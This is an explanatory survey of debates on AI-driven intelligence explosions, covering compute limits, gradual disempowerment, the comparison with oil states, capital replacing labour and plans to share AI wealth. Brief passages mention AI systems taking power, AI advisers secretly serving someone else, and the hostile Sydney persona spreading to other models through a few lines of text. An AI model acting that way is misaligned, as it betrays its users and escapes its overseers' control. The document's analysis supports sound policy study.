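The central question in the dispute is whether tests on small models reliably predict what works on large ones. If they do, a software explosion could advance AI a long way on existing chips. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and automated researchers might get better at it. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff,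 twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper and which AI companies could do in an afternoon.

Limited compute could also slow progress at the training stage. Some algorithms, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, bring large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with a little. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, AI would stop improving if the stock of chips stopped growing, no matter how good the algorithms got. But researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that bring gains without more compute.

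### Data and the work left to people

Language models learned most of what they know from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies have worked around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research also suits this method, because an AI can change some code, run it and see whether training got faster. Biology suits it much less, because cell cultures take time to grow and the results are noisy.

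This means an intelligence explosion could occur in some capabilities but not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics while remaining mediocre at work whose quality is hard to check. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in every area. Institutions would then have more time in most areas, but much less in computer security, where the abilities that speed up AI research also help attackers.

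Tasks that AI can't do could also limit the speedup. If human researchers still had to do a tenth of the work, and nothing could proceed without it, research would go only ten times as fast even if AI did the rest instantly. Making the AI cheaper or more numerous wouldn't raise that limit. Only shrinking the human share would, and halving it would double the maximum speed.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this distinction. One parameter measures how much each improvement in technology increases the research that AI can do per unit of compute, and another measures how much each improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out bottlenecks in experimental and training compute, so it addresses only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

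Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, looked at the whole economy, where research in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation, or for how long.

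Automation can also speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If a kernel already achieves half of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its performance. Early gains from AI researchers may come mostly from easily tested work like this, so a few months of rapid progress would be poor evidence of an intelligence explosion.

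### The time each round takes

If r = 1.5 and software starts out improving sixfold a year, the equation for r has the absurd consequence that software is improving ten times as fast after 18 months and infinitely fast two months later. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubted that anyone working on the subject expects this, and traced the problem partly to an assumption that improvements feed back into research instantly.

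In practice, each trip around the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time, because an AI has to find an improvement and someone or something has to build it into a system that can look for the next one. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of trips fit into any period, so efficiency can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however large the finite gain from each trip.

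Ord illustrates the alternative with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI engineers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. But this result requires the doubling time to keep shrinking without limit, which will not happen with real factories and training runs.

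Ord thinks each generation of AI probably has a minimum development time, and he describes an intelligence explosion in phases. Progress accelerates as machines take over from people and shorten each generation. Once the generations can't get any shorter, progress may settle into steady exponential growth at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off.

In the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, efficiency doubles in about two weeks by the ninth doubling, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. Each new model would therefore have to deliver about six doublings at once, a 64-fold gain, unless AI researchers could keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility and add that more efficient training would shorten the runs, but say that nobody knows how far either could go.

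Adding more AI researchers doesn't remove the delays in research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that standard growth models let research go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. In reality, no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try things in sequence. AI researchers also need ways to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their findings. Trammell worries that copies of one model approach problems too similarly, and suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr.

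Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how quickly the tools for working in parallel improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the usual condition on r still holds. If they lag somewhat, the explosion is slower, and if they lag badly, automation raises the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell proposes a test in which larger and larger teams of AI agents work on the same problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to some kind of technological explosion.

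None of this makes rapid progress safe. Ord stresses that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would still have to absorb a decade of AI progress every year. Whether progress could accelerate without limit therefore hardly matters for most purposes of government.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The calculations with r describe what happens after full automation, but Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that also applies before it. They multiply r by the extra research effort from more capable AI, and by the extra capability from more efficient software. If the product is above 1, AI progress can accelerate even if staff and hardware do not grow.

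They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. When r is 1, tripling research effort triples efficiency, so the loop sustains itself if those seven points triple research effort. That requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%.

The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point if AI had made no difference to their productivity in February 2025. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

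The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and speeding up an engineer's tasks doesn't speed up the experiments by the same amount. But 9% is an average over more than a year when AI was becoming much more useful, so the latest models may well have contributed more per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. Their calculation predates METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

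It may be impossible to tell from such measurements whether an explosion has begun. Ord shows that returns over a limited period neither confirm nor rule one out, because they can rise or fall later. He also shows that small errors near the threshold lead to completely different forecasts. He would also watch how quickly generation times are falling. METR's time horizons are a poor guide for this purpose, because an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR tests.

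Experts are also split. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers see more of what the newest systems can do, but their employers are betting on such growth.

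### Software, chips and who gains power

Besides improving software, AI could speed up its own development by designing better chips or helping to build and run more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each of these feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops more likely to do so are also slower, because new software can be used almost at once, while a new generation of chips takes years to develop and manufacture.

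A software explosion would favour very few people, because it needs no new factories or outside suppliers and could happen largely inside one company. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. A software explosion would also magnify small leads, which is the route to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. At ten times the current pace, a rival three months behind would be behind by two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret access to the best systems could threaten existing institutions.

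Who those people would be depends partly on the answer to the compute dispute. The advantage goes to whoever automates research first if clever researchers can keep making progress with the chips they have, but to whoever owns the most chips if experiments are the bottleneck. In the second case, a government could roughly identify the leader by looking at data centres. Algorithms can also leak or be stolen, which would let rivals catch up sooner than calculated.

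The chip-technology loop would probably spread power more widely, because no AI company controls the whole supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print them. Each of these firms, and its government, could slow the loop or demand a share of the gains. Chip production would involve still more people, because it requires land, electricity, raw materials and extensive construction. It would favour countries that can build on a large scale, so a country with weaker AI software but more industry, such as China, might overtake the leader. Outsiders would also have years to notice and respond.

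But the loops don't have to start at the same time. If one company went through a software explosion first, it would approach chipmakers and governments with far better AI than anyone else had, and could use it to design chips, plan factories and negotiate contracts. The slower loops would then do little to spread power.

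## Losing power without a seizure: gradual disempowerment and the sharing of wealth, from January 2025

People could also lose power without any company or government pulling far ahead. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) set out the argument, building on earlier warnings that included Paul Christiano's in 2019 about a slow-rolling catastrophe. This loss of influence could happen without an intelligence explosion, a rebellious AI or a coup. It is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called a structural risk, because most of the people involved are responding sensibly to incentives.

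Institutions serve people partly because people steer them by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, which gives them a reason to treat people tolerably well. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than deliberate control, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people. Deliberate control will then weaken too, because workers have little leverage in a strike if the company can replace them overnight.

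### Economy, state and culture

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and wages about 60% of national income, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI. A company can copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing power, and it pays no minimum wage or payroll tax for the copy. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose business to those that don't. People would also stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which would make them even easier to replace.

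Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or state benefits but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though output is rising rapidly.

States need citizens to pay taxes, fight and staff the bureaucracy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need led autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan to invest in education, which helped to bring about democracy two generations later. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the population they come from risks a coup or an uprising. AI could provide revenue, surveillance and force without any of these people. Bostrom and colleagues had made the point about security forces in 2018, and Kulveit and colleagues extended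 it to the law. If AI systems draft and interpret legislation, citizens might need an AI to find out what their rights are.

"Gradual Disempowerment" makes a less familiar argument about culture. Ideas and customs compete with one another, and until now they have all needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and eventually consume most content could keep such an ideology going regardless of what it did to people.

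An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Later models were trained on articles and posts about Sydney, and users found that a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues see this as culture that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people noticed the problem, and AI companies now usually modify their public models to stop the character from appearing.

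Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence the economy, the state and culture have on one another can do harm as easily as it can keep each in check. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing one system can also make people more dependent on another. If wages vanish and the government pays everyone an income instead, the economy provides for people again, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them.

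Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. In it, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often met organised resistance. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of very advanced AI to cause major upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't. Their argument is a good reason to expect resistance in one country to fail, but it doesn't show that governments couldn't agree on limits together.

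The argument is also hard to falsify. Relative disempowerment would look like success, with fast growth, less crime and better public services, so these improvements are not evidence against it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. These would measure how much people delegate to AI, but people can delegate to a good adviser without losing influence. A better test is whether governments that already need their citizens less than most treat those citizens worse.

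### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the effects of AI to those of oil in rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource. Most governments have a financial reason to build schools and run fair courts, because productive citizens pay more tax. A ruler with oil only needs to extract and export it. Drago and Laine argue that AI will give governments and companies the same incentive to neglect people, and that it will be stronger than in oil states, because oil runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

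They expect the change to begin in large offices, where companies will stop hiring juniors and later lay off more senior staff, one level at a time. They answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that somebody still has to fund the school, and a state has less reason to do so if it gains nothing from educated workers.

The political science behind the analogy is more mixed than the name "resource curse" suggests. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most people there stayed extremely poor.

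Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what rulers feared. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the 1970s, so he had reason to buy support with public services. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take back such concessions, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove the threat that prompted them. If so, Oman fits their broader claim that rulers look after the people they need or fear.

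Norway is a more troublesome exception. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and the country was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Drago and Laine object that few states are as well governed as Norway. But the finding applies to fairly strong democracies, not just to those as well governed as Norway, and many of the countries that stand to earn the most from AI are established democracies.

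Political scientists also dispute whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that resource wealth did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, it matters who collects the money. AI revenue goes first to private companies, so a government would have to tax them to live off it, and the companies might have more leverage than the government.

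Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of it in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway, a strong democracy, would score high on this measure, so it indicates how exposed a country is but is a poor guide to how its government will behave. The analogy with oil states is a good reason to worry about autocracies and weak democracies. For strong democracies, most of the worry has to come from the possibility that AI, unlike oil, could also replace soldiers and officials.

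### When capital replaces labour

Both arguments assume that most income will stop going to workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American labour share, the part of national income that pays for work, as remarkably stable for over a century, but Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn’t over* puts its recent fall at about five percentage points. Each point is worth about $300 billion a year, or nearly $2,000 per worker. The decline began long before ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure AI's effects.

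*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, started a wider debate in December 2025. It revisits Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars or taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without more workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. But once robots can use the extra hammers, this correction stops working.

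How far the labour share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. This kind of elasticity also matters in the dispute about compute and AI researchers. In the standard model, with technology held fixed, the ratio of capital income to wages is proportional to k^((σ − 1)/σ), where k is capital per worker. Suppose workers start with 60% of income and k grows a hundredfold. If σ is 0.5, the labour share rises to over 99%, although investors would stop adding capital long before that. If σ is 2, it falls to 13%. Even so, wages rise to 4.6 times their old level, because output grows 21-fold.

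A lower labour share makes incomes less equal because few people own much capital. In 2023 the richest 1% of Americans owned 54% of the publicly traded stock held by households, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorest half owned 1%. Imagine 100 people who have a total income of $10 million a year, split all wages equally, and own all capital in these proportions.

| Yearly income per person | Labour share 60% | Labour share 10% | Labour share 0% |
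|---|---|---|---|
| Richest person | $2.2 million | $4.9 million | $5.4 million |
| Next 9 people | $233,000 | $400,000 | $433,000 |
| Next 40 people | $66,000 | $23,500 | $15,000 |
| Poorest 50 people | $60,800 | $11,800 | $2,000 |

Without wages, total output would have to grow 30-fold before the poorest half earned as much as in the first column. The example ignores housing, which ordinary families own more of, but Trammell and Patel expect an average house to gain little value from automation.

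They also expect the gap to keep growing after the transition. People who save more would pull further ahead, and the best investments are increasingly closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines and know-how for workers whose labour was poorly used.

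In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that the labour share will fall to zero. For that to happen, he points out, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep earning enough to grow forever. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware comes out, and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn 33% a year however many machines already exist.

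Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than this suggests. Chips lose value when newer ones do more for the same price, but those newer chips also make it cheaper to keep adding machine labour. A fall in the labour share can also cause trouble without reaching zero. In one of Albrecht's intermediate scenarios, capital's share levels off at around 70%, which in the example above would roughly halve the income of the poorest 50 people unless output grew.

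### Whether people would keep control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that humans would still own this world, however unequal it became. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they earn wages, competition from new AI systems could push those wages down to subsistence level, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%. Davidson expects economic power to become very concentrated among humans, but does not expect humanity as a whole to lose it.

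A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, which AI systems will understand better than human investors do, so the human share of capital could fall to roughly zero. This argument holds for people who invest without AI help. It is less convincing for people whose own AI systems invest for them, unless those systems secretly work for someone else. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether AI systems will serve their owners.

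Formal ownership doesn't guarantee control, however. Officials in Britain still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends the money. British monarchs did notice they were losing power, though, since Parliament's side beheaded one king and drove another from the throne.

Voters might also use the state to share out the gains. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution would get easier as long as democracy lasts, because the state would no longer need to reward hard work, and people resent inherited fortunes more than earned ones. They admit that democracy might not last once workers lose their economic power, but reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy things. AI may spread that ability widely, for example by making it easier to engineer viruses.

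The same co-author replied that viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state run on machines, and that a population able to make such weapons is a liability the state would want to reduce. That seems right, since governments usually respond to terrorism with surveillance rather than by giving the public more say. Trammell and Patel show that a democracy could afford to look after everyone, but they don't explain what would keep it democratic.

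Another possible defence is to give every citizen a loyal AI adviser, which could explain a bad law, warn of its consequences and help people organise against it. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by a co-author of the original paper, agrees that this would help, but points out that companies and governments will have advisers too, and can pay for much more computing power. A person can sometimes outsmart a large company today because both rely on human brains, but a cheap model might have no chance against an expensive one. A company's AI systems can also work towards one goal, while its customers' advisers serve people with different goals.

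A commenter suggested that the government could give everyone an equally powerful AI and have these representatives debate under fixed rules, in a parliament as large as the population. Nobody could then buy an advantage, but the plan relies on the government that citizens are trying to control. Another commenter asked why companies would end up doing things catastrophic for their own shareholders. This is a serious gap in the argument, because competition explains why a company would hand decisions to AI but not why its owners would keep paying for results they hate.

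### Ways to share the gains

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a pledge under which an AI company's payments depend on its profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The table shows the proposal's illustrative rates, with the thresholds converted to dollars for a world output of $100 trillion.

| Annual profit | Share of gross world product | Share of profit in this band to give away |
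|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over $10 trillion | Over 10% | 50% |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so it would have owed almost nothing. A company with a profit of $500 billion would owe $4 billion, and one with a profit of $5 trillion would owe $809 billion, or about $100 for every person alive.

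The pledge's main weakness is that a company owes nothing if it spends all its revenue on chips and research, as OpenAI has been doing. Its owners also keep full control, and someone would have to enforce the pledge against them when they were richer than most governments.

OpenAI had a similar rule from 2019, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and gave the rest to its nonprofit parent. Drago and Laine criticised the company's plan to drop the cap. OpenAI dropped it in October 2025 and instead gave the nonprofit about 26% of its shares. The shares are worth something even if the company never reports a profit, but the nonprofit's board decides how to spend the money, and the public has no claim to it.

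A national wealth fund would give the public such a claim. Citizens would own capital before their wages fell, and would not have to win a tax on the rich afterwards. Anthropic's October 2025 list of policy ideas included funds with stakes in AI, along with taxes on the tokens that AI models produce. Bostrom proposed in 2025 that AI developers merge into one or a few publicly traded companies under strict regulation, so that anyone could invest. That would help people with savings, but 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022.

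Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive worldwide tax on capital. In the example above, with no wages left, a 30% tax on capital income shared out equally would raise the income of the poorest half from $2,000 to $31,400. If output also doubled, the poorest half would be slightly better off than when wages made up 60% of income. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because people care less about leaving money to their heirs than about spending it themselves, so this tax would discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would. They would also top up small inheritances, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. Taxes on land and other natural resources don't discourage production, but these resources earn only about 5% of income.

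A capital tax in one country would be easy to escape, and automation would make it easier. If investors move new investment abroad, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, or after one year if it earns 100%. A tax haven could then outgrow the countries trying to punish it, which is why Trammell and Patel want the tax to be global.

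Albrecht argues that even a global tax would miss its target, because savers can respond by saving less. Companies would build fewer machines, so workers would produce less and their wages would fall. This objection is strong for the decades in which most people still live on wages, but weak after that. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth.

The economist Basil Halperin pointed out that governments could tax consumption or land instead. In January 2026 Trammell and Patel added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving. But the tax would still let ownership become more concentrated, and they want to spread ownership because it brings power as well as income.

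Altman suggested in May 2024 that instead of a basic income, everyone might get a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or donate. Drago and Laine want AI that serves individual users and makes their work more valuable. Either proposal would give people a means of producing something, which a monthly payment doesn't. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep human labour necessary forever, because every rise in wages makes it more profitable to replace people. If they are right, most people would probably sell their compute and live on the proceeds. They would depend on the data centre's operator to keep honouring their share, much as recipients of a state income would depend on the state.

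## The March 2025 agenda for preparing institutions

The value of a global capital tax or a share in a data centre depends on the institution that enforces it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse try to work out what governments and others should do before AI progress accelerates, and what can safely wait.

MacAskill and Moorhouse thought a world with perfectly obedient AI could still go badly, for example because the wrong people were giving the orders. They agreed that a takeover by AI systems is a serious risk, but they rejected the view, which they considered common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. On that view, if alignment fails, AI systems take power permanently and nothing else matters. If it succeeds, people can ask their superintelligent AI to solve the remaining problems.

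### A century of progress in a decade

The case for urgency starts with the number of AI systems that could do research. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. A million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and less than three years later a million tokens from a better model cost $0.04. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many copies of the same model to run each year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

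MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. If that effort grows 25-fold a year, it equals only 4% of the human total a year before matching it and about 25 times the human total a year after, so research output would give very little warning of the change.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model that allows for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. In it, technology grows at the rate αS^λA^(−β), where S is research effort, A is the level of technology, α is a constant, and λ and β mean the same as in the formula r = λ/β. They set λ at 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers make discoveries only about 30 times as fast. They set β at 2.4, an estimate based on the years 1930 to 2015.

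If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology in this model eventually grows by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% / 2.4). For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10, and then grow by 40% a year as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, research effort would be about 620 times its starting level. If it grew steadily instead, it would have to double roughly every year.

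| | Growth in research effort per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4% | 1.5-fold |
| Needed for a century of progress in a decade | About 2-fold | 600-fold to 1,000-fold |
| AI after parity, slow case | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| AI after parity, fast case | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The slow case assumes that companies can no longer train larger models because they have run out of electricity, and that AI does not set off a software feedback loop. Each year, computing power for running models still doubles and efficiency still improves 2.5-fold. Technology would advance as much as it would in more than 300 years at the historical rate, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether r is above 1. The model's equivalent of r for the whole economy is only about 0.3, but progress still speeds up because AI adds so many researchers.

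The argument requires AI that can do nearly all the mental work of research, followed by another decade of growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably reach that point within two decades. They start counting the ten years only then, so a delay would only postpone the century of progress.

The argument also requires extra AI researchers to remain useful when laboratories and experiments are scarce. To allow for this scarcity, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that mental work makes up 70% of the input to research and that everything else stays fixed. They round the requirement up to a 10,000-fold increase in AI research effort, which the slow case exceeds by a factor of 1,000. But this version of the model has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that enough thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. The same assumption is the main point of dispute about AI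 research and compute.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a model less favourable to their case, which they credit to Trammell. In it, AI researchers first do work that many can do at once, but eventually have to wait for experiments that must run in sequence. The speed of progress then depends on the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort makes technology grow about 13 times as fast, even if ideas get no harder to find. Since effort would reach that level only at the end of the decade, the average speedup would be about sevenfold. They concede that on these assumptions their case "no longer seems clear".

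They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. One reason is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance rapidly even if medicine made no progress. Another is that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments. The first reason is sound, but it also means that dangers and remedies may arrive at different times. Software might help someone design a pathogen long before a vaccine against it had completed trials.

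### The industrial explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an industrial explosion, in which AI-run factories build robots and more factories at a rapid and sustained pace. If robots were as capable as skilled workers, industry could build the workers it needs, and a shortage of people would no longer limit its growth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate the speed in two ways. A good humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and, they estimate, could work five times the hours of an employee with a 40-hour week. If it replaced a worker earning $50,000, it would bring in $250,000 a year, minus perhaps $25,000 for electricity, repairs and other costs. It would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could buy another. Factories would multiply more slowly. If a factory takes two years to build a copy of itself, and three quarters of factories are doing so at any time, the total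 doubles about every two and a half years.

The six-month estimate applies only to the first robots. It values their work at today's wages, which would fall as more robots competed for the same jobs. It also assumes that the robots can do the work, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in early 2025 to an extremely drunk person's. Even at the slower rate, industry would grow 16-fold in a decade.

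The economy could keep growing for a long time, because human energy production is only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Countries that reinvest more of their income, or care less about environmental damage, would grow fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that this could shift power from democracies to authoritarian states, perhaps decisively. More industry would also make existing dangers worse, since an economy 1,000 times as large could build 1,000 times as many nuclear warheads.

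### When institutions stay slow

To illustrate the effect on governments, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. After the real crisis, his brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led them to take a very different and much riskier course.

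The danger comes from some things speeding up while others, such as human thought, stay slow. If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same course in less time. To illustrate the mismatch, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing a century of normal length in which people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Official procedures would stay slow too. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the FDA has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times as fast, a delay like that would span about ten months of progress at today's pace.

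The Cuban missile crisis is a slightly misleading example. It lasted 13 days partly because ships had to cross an ocean and advisers needed time to argue, and faster invention might not shorten either. Rapid progress would be more likely to make crises more frequent, because new weapons would keep upsetting the balance between states. In the compressed history, the world comes close to nuclear war more than once a year, so governments have little time to learn from one emergency before the next.

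### What can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term grand challenges for the developments that would matter most for how the future goes:

- AI systems could take power from people.
- New weapons could be cheap and hard to defend against. One deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar.
- A country, company or individual could gain more power than anyone else could check.
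- Rulers could make their values permanent by relying on AI officials and soldiers whose loyalty never wavers.
- Competition could reward whoever takes the most risks.
- Persuasive AI could spread false beliefs, or make people so suspicious that they ignore good advice.
- Governments would have to settle the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.
- Enormous new wealth could fail to reach most people.

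*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the most important challenges might be ones nobody has thought of. Many of the challenges it lists are not really about AI, just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines.

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept the objection that an aligned superintelligence would handle all this better than people can now. They think it makes little sense to search by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or ways of reshaping human preferences, which would probably come late.

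But some challenges come too early to leave to superintelligence. People could use AI well short of superintelligence to take over a country or an AI company. They would then control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before the danger of AI takeover, because AI could seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

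In other cases the chance to deal with a challenge comes well before the challenge itself. The norms countries are setting now for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. Treaties also take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so whoever holds power at the start of an intelligence explosion will probably still hold it when the most important decisions come up.

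The best chance for a power-sharing agreement also comes early, while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. For example, if a country values resources by their square root, four times as much is only twice as good. A 20% chance of everything is then worth the same to it as a guaranteed 4%, so it would much prefer a guaranteed 20%.

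The deal becomes impossible if both sides are too confident. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each will demand at least 56%, and no division can satisfy both. The winner would also need a reason to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very challenging to make such promises credible and suggest that AI could help, but the agreement may then depend on technology that arrives after countries need to reach it.

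The paper's argument is therefore stronger for preparation that requires getting people to agree or putting someone in office than for preparation that consists of thinking. A superintelligent adviser might draft a better treaty in an afternoon than a commission could in five years, but legislatures would still have to ratify it.

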